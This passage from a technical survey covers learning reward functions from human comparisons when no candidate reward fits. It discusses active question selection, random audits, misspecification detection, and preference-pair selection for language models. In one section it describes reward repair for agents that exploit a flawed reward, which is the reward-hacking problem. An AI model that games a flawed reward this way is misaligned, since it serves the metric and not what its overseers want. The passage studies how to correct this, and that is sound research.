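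The argument for the method also depends on this, since it assumes that the best candidate predicts the person's answer to every question with almost the right probability. The paper calls this assumption mild, but it amounts to realizability. When it fails, agreement between candidates is weak evidence that they agree with the person. Once the learner in the seasoning example is nearly certain that "hotter is better", its two draws almost always match, so no further question seems useful. The paper also proves that, for certain measures, picking one question at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement, but this too is improvement in agreement between candidates.

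Maximum regret, an earlier rule that the paper discusses, comes closer to what a cook needs. It selects two plausible rewards that would each lead to a poor result if the other were true, and the person compares the top option under each. On the 32-dish menu, the person would compare dishes with heats of 1 and 0.30. They would choose the milder dish, which favors "milder is better", the reward with the lower regret, even though that reward is wrong about almost every other pair.

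A learner with N candidates could extend this into a knockout contest between their top options. After at most N − 1 questions, it would find the candidate whose top option the person likes best. This requires the person's judgments to be stable and free of cycles, but it doesn't require realizability. It is practical only if the list is short and the learner can work out the best option under each reward, which is hard for a robot. The winner can still be poor, as in the seasoning example, where no candidate leads to a dish of heat 0.6.

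### Repairing the reward with comparisons of the agent's own behaviour

If an agent maximizes a flawed reward, its own behaviour shows where the reward is too high. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this in a method called preference-based reward repair:

1. Start with a reward that a person wrote by hand, and train an agent to maximize it.
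2. Ask the person to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples.
3. Fit a correction and add it to the original reward. The fit favours leaving the reward alone where it already agrees with the person, and lowering the score of the rejected behaviour where it doesn't.
4. Train the agent on the corrected reward and repeat.

The paper proves two kinds of guarantee. The first covers a variant that sometimes explores other policies. Its total regret over T rounds is at most on the order of √T, so its average regret per round tends to zero. This guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is linear in known features and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

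The second guarantee covers the version that was tested. Once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds even if the true reward is not in the class, but the corrected reward must match every preference collected so far. The person must also answer without noise and judge each trajectory by how far its actions fall short of the best ones.

The guarantee requires a reward that matches every preference, and the seasoning example shows what can happen without one. Suppose the reference policy serves a dish of heat 0.5, and the only candidate rewards are "hotter is better" and "milder is better." The cook first serves heat 1, and the person prefers the reference dish. The cook switches to "milder is better" and serves heat 0, and the person again prefers the reference dish. Neither reward matches both answers, so the guarantee doesn't apply,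 and the cook may keep switching, much like the Bayesian learner whose beliefs never settle because they determine which questions it asks.

Now suppose the correction can lower the score of any single dish, and heats come in steps of 0.01. The cook starts at heat 1 and loses 30 comparisons in a row, until it reaches heat 0.70, which the person likes exactly as much as the reference dish. The repair succeeds because the correction has added many more reward functions to the class. A correction that also lowered the scores of similar dishes would need fewer comparisons.

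Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems: pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, traffic control and a robot that waters tomatoes. It outperformed the reference policy in all four, and matched or beat the other methods with the same number of comparisons. Simulated people judged the comparisons using the true reward and the Bradley–Terry model. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the agent perform worse, so the repaired reward still contained harmful errors.

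Tien and colleagues had less success with a simpler version. They repeatedly trained a robot, added comparisons of its latest behaviour to the data and updated the reward. After 50 rounds, the test error was very low, but the robot still performed poorly. The tasks differ, so this does not show which part of the method matters. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that their method became less stable and less effective when they fitted the reward in the standard way.

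Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which repeated correction works even though the reward never covers everything the person values. At regular intervals, the person gives the agent a new reward covering the attributes that matter most then. If the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step improves the person's situation until the most important attributes matter equally. If the agent may waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. These results require each temporary reward to be exactly right about the attributes it covers while the others stay at their current levels, but it does not have to be right everywhere.

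## Can the learner tell that no reward fits?

If a learner could detect that all its candidate rewards fit badly, it could stop, ask for help or act more cautiously. The usual ways of choosing questions and updating beliefs don't show this, and the learner can end up almost certain of a reward that is wrong on a third of the person's judgments. Asking a few random questions is often enough to expose the problem, but finding the cause takes more work.

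### Why the misfit stays hidden

Learners such as CAL and A² request judgments only where the remaining rewards disagree, so they never detect a mistake that all of those rewards share. A learner that abstains also misses these mistakes, because it abstains only where its rewards disagree. Batch cutting does request some contradicted judgments, but it treats them as false answers.

Bayesian learners miss the problem for a different reason. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that such learners work out which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. If every candidate had assigned the observed answers a thousandth of the probability it did, the posterior would be the same, because Bayes' rule divides by the total over all candidates. That total shows how well the class predicted the answers, but a learner that keeps only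 the posterior discards it.

A learner can check the fit directly by counting the answers that contradict its chosen reward. Suppose the seasoning learner assumes that 10% of answers are slips, asks 20 random questions and settles on "hotter is better". About two answers should then contradict that reward, but on average 6.4 do. If the reward and the slip rate were right, six or more contradictions would occur only about 1% of the time.

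This check depends on the questions being random. Under the removal rule from the Bayesian example, a learner that favours "hotter is better" asks only questions whose answers support it. The learner predicts two contradictions in 20 answers and gets none, so the fit looks better than expected.

### Auditing with random questions

The cheapest remedy is an audit. The learner draws comparisons at random from the reference distribution, including ones it thinks it can already answer, and puts them to the person. If the surviving reward contradicts a share e of judgments, the chance that n questions expose at least one contradiction is

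1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of judgments the survivor contradicts | 68% | 32% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needed for a 95% chance of a contradiction | 3 | 8 | 29 | 149 | 299 |

The size of the class doesn't matter, because the learner chooses the survivor before the audit begins. The audit needs new answers, since the survivor may match the old ones only because the learner used them to select it.

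An answer that contradicts the surviving reward shows that this reward is wrong, but another reward in the class might still be right. To show that no reward in the class fits, the learner needs a set of answers that none of them can reproduce. In the seasoning class, one "hotter" answer and one "milder" answer are enough, and eight random questions produce both about 95% of the time.

In the halving search that went wrong because of the coriander dish, the surviving candidate has an ideal heat of 0.5 and is wrong on 18% of pairs, so 16 random questions have a 95% chance of including a pair it gets wrong. The answers that contradict it place the ideal above 0.5, while the answer about the coriander dish places it below 0.5. No ideal heat fits both, but the learner can detect this only if it has kept the earlier answers.

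The learner needs more answers to test a richer class of rewards. If a reward is linear in 20 features, some set of weights will match any 20 answers, provided that no comparison's feature differences are a linear combination of the others'. The learner therefore can't tell from the first 20 answers whether the class fits.

Certifying high precision with an audit also takes many random questions. If n of them produce no contradictions, the learner can be 95% confident that the error is below about 3/n. The halving search needs twenty answers to locate an ideal heat to within a millionth of the scale, but checking that the resulting reward is wrong on less than a millionth of pairs would take about three million. The learner therefore loses most of the benefit of choosing its questions if it has to verify its result to the same precision.

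A cook mostly needs to know whether the dish the reward recommends is any good, which takes far fewer questions to check. On the 32-dish menu where "hotter is better" is wrong only about the hottest dish, 47 random comparisons give a 95% chance of finding a contradiction. Comparing the hottest dish with any other finds one in a single question.

### Telling misfit from noise

If a person slips on 10% of answers, at least one answer in a 29-question audit will probably contradict even a perfect reward. The learner can tell slips from stable judgments by repeating the questions on which the person contradicted the surviving reward.

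Suppose the surviving reward is wrong about 5% of the person's stable judgments, and the person also slips at random on 10% of answers. About 14% of answers will contradict the surviving reward, but only 32% of those contradictions will reflect a stable judgment. If the person gives the same answer when asked again, the probability that it reflects a stable judgment rises to 81%, and a second repeat raises it to 97%. An audit of 29 questions would produce about four contradictions, so asking those questions twice more would add about eight questions.

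The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every question. In practice, people are less consistent when two options are nearly equal. Someone who is completely undecided would repeat their first answer twice in a row a quarter of the time, so close comparisons need more repeats. The repeats should also be far enough apart that the person doesn't remember what they said, as in the kidney allocation study.

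If a person's judgments consistently contradict the learned reward, and no other reward in the class removes the contradictions, this suggests that no reward in the class fits. The contradictions alone don't show whether the class lacks a feature, the judgments form a cycle, or the learner was wrong about what the person was choosing between.

### Measuring how well the class explains each input

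Bobu and colleagues built a robot that estimates whether its reward class can explain each correction a person makes. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm a little, so an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the arm closer to the table.

Bobu and colleagues assume that people don't waste effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push. Its confidence in its own interpretation is

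β = k / (2 × (actual effort − least effort))

where effort is the square of the push's strength and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose only the downward part of a push changes the arm's height. A push with a downward part of 3 and a sideways part of 4 has an effort of 25, when 9 would have been enough. If the sideways part were only 1, the effort would be 10, and β would be 16 times as high.

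They first tested this on recorded pushes from 12 people, whom they asked to correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then varied which features the robot's model included. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

The robot uses β to estimate c, the probability that a correction concerns something it knows about. Restated for rewards instead of costs, its update is

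new weights = old weights + α × c × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. Earlier methods in effect always used c = 1. When c is close to zero, the robot hardly learns from the push at all.

In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method had significantly lower regret than the old one (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two performed about equally (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

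*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief over the reward and β. A high β means the person nearly always acts as the reward predicts, and β = 0 means they act at random. If the most probable β is low under every candidate reward, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or discard the demonstration.

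Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct reward with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it spread probability evenly over all the rewards at the lowest values of β.

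The method also produced both false confidence and false doubt. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once. A single demonstration therefore seemed poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature. All 12 demonstrations together still led it to the right reward.

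The 2020 paper identifies the first kind of error as a fundamental limitation. For any one input, a rich class usually contains a wrong reward that can explain it, and only many varied inputs will rule that reward out. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the same principles could apply to comparisons, where an estimated slip rate could replace β. On random pairs, the seasoning learner would estimate that the person slips on 32% of answers, which should prompt it to repeat some questions. Under the removal rule with "hotter is better" in the lead, it would estimate a slip rate of zero, because any measure of confidence covers only the questions the learner has asked.

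### Options the person never considered

Misfit can arise even when the candidates include the right reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

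In simulations, a person demonstrated the best path they could think of across a grid containing lava, but the robot was wrong about which set of paths they had chosen from. The table gives the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the correct set, averaged over 24 runs per case. A negative number means the mistake happened to help.

| Who considers the best path | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
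|---|---|---|
| Both | Is part of the person's set | 0.04 |
| Both | Contains the person's set and more | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlaps with the person's set | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Contains the person's set and more | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Partly overlaps with the person's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so the mistake often made no difference. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad runs, with a maximum regret of 24.7. In this case, the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's assumed set. The robot then infers the opposite of the person's preference, such as a preference for a longer path through more lava.

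The first two rows cancel out, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would choose the same path from either set, and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. Swapping the two sets then turns any harm into an equal benefit, so the expected regret is zero. Real biases may not be symmetric. When the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, they overlooked one that avoided the lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

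The robot detects the problem only if the person chooses something it had ruled out as impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default. They also suggest assuming a large set of options, because this makes the worst case less likely. But a larger set rules out fewer choices, so the robot gets fewer warnings.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the learner shows both options. It could still arise if the person overlooks part of what they see.

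### Asking about features that earlier teaching left unclear

Merker and colleagues study a narrower problem, in which the robot has the right features but the person taught some of them badly in the demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may focus on a laptop and forget about the distance to people nearby.

The method first sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, starts over on the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. Because the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, the usual rule for choosing informative questions selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

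In simulations, this starting belief improved the reward of the chosen trajectories over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions, and by up to 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, both the starting belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than separately.

Merker and colleagues assume that the list of features includes everything that matters. Their method can find a listed feature that the person neglected, but not one that the designer left off the list. The explanations could even hide a missing feature, because if people follow the instruction to focus on the distance to a person, their answers won't reflect anything else they care about. Questions that focus people on one feature are useful for learning its weight, but an audit should let people judge each option as a whole.

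### Adding what was missing

The obvious response to misfit is to enlarge the class of candidate rewards, and the contradictions can suggest how. In the seasoning example, "hotter is better" fails exactly on pairs whose midpoint is above 0.6, which suggests a reward with an ideal heat. If all the contradictions involve one dish, the missing feature is more likely to be among its ingredients. Bobu and colleagues propose switching to a more expressive class when confidence is low under every reward, though this requires more data and computation. However, adding features of individual options can't resolve a cycle in the preferences.

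The learner should keep the person's actual answers and use them to score the new rewards, but discard the answers it inferred. CAL and DHM infer an answer when all the plausible rewards in the old class imply it, and a new reward may imply a different one.

A Bayesian learner also gives any reward outside its class a prior probability of zero, which no number of answers can raise. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose an "open-minded" Bayesianism that sets aside some probability for a catch-all, meaning every hypothesis nobody has formulated yet. A new hypothesis takes its prior from this reserve, and the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses stay the same.

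In their example, a food inspector tests five of a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five test positive. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds are now 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only 0.03% of the time, so she considers a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and always show positive. If she gives this a prior of 1%, the same five results raise it to about 98%.

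The catch-all leaves room for the new hypothesis, but it makes no definite predictions, so she can't test it against the results. She has to notice for herself that both of her original hypotheses fit badly.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that once someone adds the true hypothesis, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, provided that only finitely many hypotheses are ever added. This is because, after the last addition, it is an ordinary Bayesian learner with the true hypothesis in its class.

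If new hypotheses keep arriving forever, convergence can fail under all the versions that Wenmackers and Romeijn propose. The problem is hypotheses made to fit past data. Suppose a coin is fair, and after 20 tosses someone proposes a hypothesis under which exactly those 20 results were certain. The fair-coin hypothesis gave them a probability of about one in a million. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the new hypothesis is about a thousand times as probable as the true one. Further tosses will refute it if its predictions are wrong, but by then another such hypothesis may have taken its place.

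Sterkenburg and de Heide solve this by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the earlier data exactly as well as the learner did, so it enters with a posterior equal to its prior. The priors of all new hypotheses must also come from a limited reserve of prior probability. They prove that once the true hypothesis has been added, the learner's predictions of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if false hypotheses are still being added.

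Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted old evidence to be able to support a new hypothesis, but this rule prevents that. The inspector's contaminated-strips hypothesis would start at 1% despite the five positive tests. Each further positive would multiply its odds against the careless-kitchen hypothesis by five, so it would become the more probable of the two after three more.

For a preference learner, the true hypothesis has to include the right slip rate as well as the right reward. The theorem also guarantees accurate predictions only for the questions the learner goes on to ask, and it doesn't guarantee that the learner will identify the right reward. As before, a learner that asks only about dishes milder than 0.5 can't tell a newly added reward with an ideal of 0.6 from "hotter is better", but eight random questions have a 95% chance of including one that distinguishes the two.

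## How much misfit cancels the benefit of choosing the questions?

The benefit shrinks gradually as misfit grows, so no single amount of misfit cancels it. On ordinary classification data, choosing the questions reduces the number needed by at least two thirds when the final model is wrong less than 10% of the time. In a simulated example where the best model is wrong 21% of the time, it reduces the number by almost nothing. This agrees with the theory, in which an agnostic learner can reduce the number of questions only to about a fraction ν of the original, where ν is the best model's error rate. The evidence on human values is more limited, because it comes mostly from simulated people who answer a few dozen questions.

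### Simulated moral judgments

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who choose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case had 3 to 15 features, usually with values from 1 to 10. Each simulated person answered 5 to 50 comparisons, and the learner fitted a linear reward to the answers. The researchers scored that reward on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 simulated people for each setting.

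They compared random questions with two active methods. Both methods draw 1,000 fresh comparisons at each step and pick one. The "version-space" method picks the comparison that the current reward scores closest to a tie. Despite its name, it eliminates nothing, so it is closer to uncertainty sampling than to CAL. The Bayesian method picks the comparison whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the weights. When the simulated people used linear rewards and answered without noise, both methods beat random questions in every case.

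Keswani and colleagues then kept the learner's reward class linear and changed how the simulated people judged:

- **Decision trees.** The person judges by a few cut-offs. The Bayesian method was slightly more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons if there were many features. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse.
- **Interactions.** The weight of one feature depends on the value of another. Accuracy fell as the number of interactions rose. Both active methods could still beat random questions after 30 comparisons if there were far fewer interactions than features.
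- **Missing features.** The more features the learner lacked, the lower its accuracy and the smaller the lead of the active methods.

Tang and colleagues point out that misfit can hurt an active learner more than a passive one because the active learner relies on its model to choose the questions as well as to interpret the answers. When questions are chosen at random, misfit affects only the interpretation.

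Ties may cause part of the trouble with trees. A tree that applies two cut-offs in a row sorts all cases into four groups, so at least a quarter of random pairs fall in the same group and get equal scores. By the paper's definition, the simulated person then always picks the second case. A linear reward can match that answer only half the time, because it prefers the same case in either order, while the person picks whichever comes second. Every reward in the class would therefore contradict at least an eighth of the judgments. Deeper trees have more groups and can have fewer ties. The simulations used deeper trees when there were more features, which could help explain why the active methods did better in those simulations.

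In the gambling simulations of Sloman and colleagues, adaptive questions did systematically worse than random ones under misfit, whereas here they often did as well as random ones. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because their log-likelihood measure penalizes confident mistakes more than accuracy does.

Keswani and colleagues also say that an active learner might still converge to the best linear reward, although that reward would have a fairly high error. Their runs are too short to show whether it does. With 15 features, 50 answers are little more than three per weight, so the runs mainly test how quickly each method improves at the start. Distinguishing a wrong limit from slow progress would require many repeated runs for the CAL learner in the seasoning example and long runs for the Bayesian learner under the removal rule.

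### Comparing misfit with noise

In the same simulations, noise seems to do less harm than misfit. When Keswani and colleagues added random noise to the difference between two cases' rewards, the Bayesian method still outperformed random questions, even at high noise levels. With a noise standard deviation of 2, it did so after as few as 20 comparisons.

However, a noise level of 2 is small on this scale. The weights are uniform between −1 and 1 and the features run from 1 to 10, so one feature's contribution to the reward difference has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Hiding one feature from the learner therefore disturbs the answers slightly more than this noise does. If the hidden feature is independent of the others, a learner that never repeats a question can't distinguish its effect from noise. To find out whether misfit is worse than noise, the simulations would have to compare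 the two at the same error rate.

Under a different kind of noise, where the simulated people drew new weights around a fixed average before every answer, the active methods did no better than asking random questions at almost every noise level.

### How the saving depends on the final error

*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) roughly quantifies the relationship by measuring how many random labels it takes to match one chosen label. The study used logistic regression on 21 real datasets from fields including healthcare, ecology and physics. The learner started with 100 random labels and could request more, up to 1,000 in total.

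The saving rose with the inverse of the final error (correlation 0.79). Whenever the final error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling. In a simulation of two overlapping clusters, random sampling needed more than five times as many labels as uncertainty sampling when the best line was wrong on 1% of points, but less than 1.1 times as many when greater overlap made even the best line wrong on 21%.

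As before, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer. Uncertainty sampling keeps this factor close to 0.25. For random questions, the average of p(1 − p) lies between half the error rate and the full error rate, provided that the model is calibrated. This means that among all the answers to which it gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out as predicted. Dividing 0.25 by that average gives, for large samples and a suitably symmetric distribution of data,

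1/(4 × error) < random labels needed per chosen label < 1/(2 × error)

The ratio also never falls below 1, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

We can apply this formula to missing features as a rough guide. Suppose a person gives equal weight to ten independent features, the differences between options are normally distributed, and the learner sees only some of the features. The best linear reward is then the sum of the features it sees.

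| Features hidden, out of ten | Error of the best linear reward | Random questions needed per chosen question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 to 4.9 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| 5 | 25% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 | 35% | 1 to 1.4 |

On this estimate, active learning is still clearly worthwhile with one feature missing but loses most of its value once half are missing. This fits the narrowing gap in Keswani and colleagues' simulations.

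The formula does not require random answers. Mussmann and Liang give an example in which every point has a fixed label and no line separates the two classes, yet the model is calibrated. But their proof assumes that the model is right on average near its decision boundary, so that chosen and random questions lead to the same weights. Misfit can break that assumption, as it did for the learners whose limit depended on their questions. The datasets also provide little evidence about such cases, because Mussmann and Liang excluded two on which uncertainty sampling ended with a clearly lower error than training on all the data.

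Other evidence suggests that factors besides the error rate also matter. *On the Fragility of Active Learners* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024) reports about 1,000 text-classification experiments that varied the dataset, batch size, classifier and text representation. Active learning helped only in a narrow set of circumstances.

*Interactive Machine Learning* gives a stricter theoretical threshold. Its guarantee for learners that abstain still holds under misfit if the misfit is no larger than the error the designer will accept. A designer who wants a smaller error then needs a class of candidate rewards that fits better, as well as more questions.

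### How people answer

The repeated kidney-allocation questions mentioned earlier come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and the analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

When a pair had an obvious choice, almost everyone gave the same answer each time. The detailed results show that, on pairs that divided the participants, an average of 10% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. This range is narrower than the 10–18% cited earlier. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer.

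People were least consistent when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for active learning because an uncertainty-based learner tends to select these near-ties. Boerstler and colleagues note that the answers are also the most informative about where a person switches from favoring one patient to the other, so a learner cannot simply avoid them.

They also tested whether people's underlying priorities change. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models agreed over all possible pairs of patients. The table shows average agreement for random forests, which are flexible models that combine many decision trees.

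| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| A fixed rule applied without error, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Models fitted to the answers of a perfectly consistent rule disagree on more than 11% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule. Models fitted to real people's answers disagree on a further 7 to 9% of pairs, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But some of this gap could come from people answering close pairs inconsistently, which the fixed rule never does.

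If priorities do shift, early answers can mislead an active learner in two ways, since it uses them both to estimate the reward and to choose later questions. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who began with several features and then switched to using only the most important one. With five features and a switch after ten answers, the Bayesian method was doing better than random questions again within about ten more answers. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the run.

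The kidney data show inconsistency and perhaps changing priorities, but they do not measure how many stable judgments a linear reward would contradict. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might answer differently.

### Why ordinary experiments can hide a wrong limit

Most active learning experiments use a finite pool of questions and never ask the same one twice. If such an experiment runs until the pool is used up, the active learner and a learner that picks questions at random have asked the same questions and reach the same result. A method that would converge to the wrong result with unlimited questions could therefore still look sound in these experiments.

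In *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency*, Li (2020) studied active learning without this restriction. Earlier work had found that an uncertainty-sampling learner's logistic loss can rise as it gathers more labels, if it may choose the same point repeatedly. Li shows that this happens because the learner eventually alternates between the two points closest to its decision boundary. Each answer pushes the boundary slightly towards the other point, which then becomes the most uncertain, and the learner never returns to the rest of the data.

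Regularization makes this worse. The penalty on large weights stays fixed while the total loss grows, so the penalty matters less with every answer, and the learner becomes very confident based on two points. In one of Li's datasets, the two classes are normal distributions with equal variance, so logistic regression is the correct model. Uncertainty sampling can therefore fail even without misfit, and an experiment on misfit needs a realizable comparison to separate the two causes.

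### Choosing comparisons for language models

Recent experiments with language models use far more comparisons, and their results depend heavily on how those comparisons are chosen. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new replies to compare during training. The active method selected the prompts with the most uncertain replies, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in the model's implied reward. Other models judged the pairs.

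Actively choosing the pairs brought no consistent gain over picking them at random. On a harmlessness task with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a small Qwen model beat its starting version 85% of the time when trained on random pairs and 66% of the time when trained on chosen pairs. With a stronger open reward model as the judge, the two methods differed by less than five percentage points on all three models tested. Choosing the pairs also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9.

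Choosing the questions did help when training was fragile. With two other judges, some runs of the Gemma-2B model on random pairs collapsed, and its average score on standard tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. With chosen pairs, the average changed by less than half a point. These averages cover only three runs each. Win rates can also be a poor guide to quality. In one example, a model that had come to produce only empty replies still won more than 70% of comparisons according to its judge.

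Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing the questions brought no gain because modern models need little steering and their own replies already provide varied and useful comparisons, so random pairs work well. They do not attribute the result to misfit. If they are right, random questions can do as well as chosen ones even when a candidate reward matches human judgments.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) reports large gains from a different rule. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote replies, a selection method picked two, and a judge model decided which was better. The researchers used this data to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for chatbots as insignificant.

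| How the method picks a pair | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Replies likely to be best (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Replies likely to be best (MaxMinLCB) | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in training data was smaller for reward models.

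This is surprising if the aim of a question is to reduce uncertainty, since a confident learner should gain little from a pair with a large gap. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a less noisy training signal, whereas methods that look for the best replies often compare two good ones. The kidney data give this some support, because people were also most consistent when one option was clearly better.

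Neither experiment measures the effect of misfit directly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge scores each reply separately and prefers the one with the higher average, so its preferences cannot form a cycle, though a person's might. Neither paper reports how many of the judge's decisions the best available reward model would still contradict. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares choosing questions by uncertainty with other ways of collecting comparisons, but uses models with about the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues write that active methods for language models often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks.

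A more direct test would be to train reward models of several sizes on the same judge's answers. Researchers could estimate ν for each size from the error that remains after training on a very large random sample, then compare chosen and random questions at each size.

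## What to aim at when values are richer than any class the learner holds

A larger reward class usually lowers ν, the share of judgments that even the best reward contradicts. For human values, we have several reasons to doubt that any class a learner could use would bring ν to zero. If ν stays above zero, someone has to decide what the learner should aim at, because the person's judgments don't determine it.

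### Why to expect misfit

In a linear reward, each feature adds a fixed amount to an option's value. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, named the mistake of assuming that moral factors combine this way. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates it with an argument by James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin, while another, who had planned the same thing, finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems morally worse, so Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. This conclusion follows only if a factor contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

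A learner with a linear reward makes the same inference when it asks about two options that differ in one feature and applies the answer regardless of the other features. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Any fixed weight on happiness gets at least one of these judgments wrong. A designer can't just take a better class from moral psychology because, as Keswani and colleagues point out, moral psychologists disagree about how people make such judgments.

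Learners that infer a reward from a person's actions instead of asking questions, as in inverse reinforcement learning, face further problems. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans explained that such a learner may be wrong about what the person can do, what they know or what they are planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk.

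They also simulated a person called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed all her behaviour to noise. A second learner also allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she didn't care. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that human behaviour depends on preferences in far more complex ways than any standard model allows.

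### A preference that no Markov reward expresses

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which score each action by the current state and ignore what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such rewards cannot express some tasks. Its simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

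Suppose a cook serves lunch and dinner, and each meal can be hot or mild. The person wants one hot meal and one mild meal a day, in either order. Let L be the score for lunch and D the score for dinner. The scores of the two days the person likes add up to

(L(hot) + D(mild)) + (L(mild) + D(hot))

The two days they dislike, with both meals hot or both mild, add up to

(L(hot) + D(hot)) + (L(mild) + D(mild))

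These totals are equal, so the two good days cannot both score higher than the two bad ones. Discounting dinner because it comes later doesn't change this, because it multiplies both dinner scores by the same factor.

Four comparisons pair a good day with a bad one, and any reward that distinguishes hot from mild at both meals gets exactly two of them right. For example, a reward that favours hot food at both meals correctly ranks the mixed days above the all-mild day but wrongly ranks the all-hot day above them. On these comparisons ν is 50%, and the learner cannot do better whatever questions it asks.

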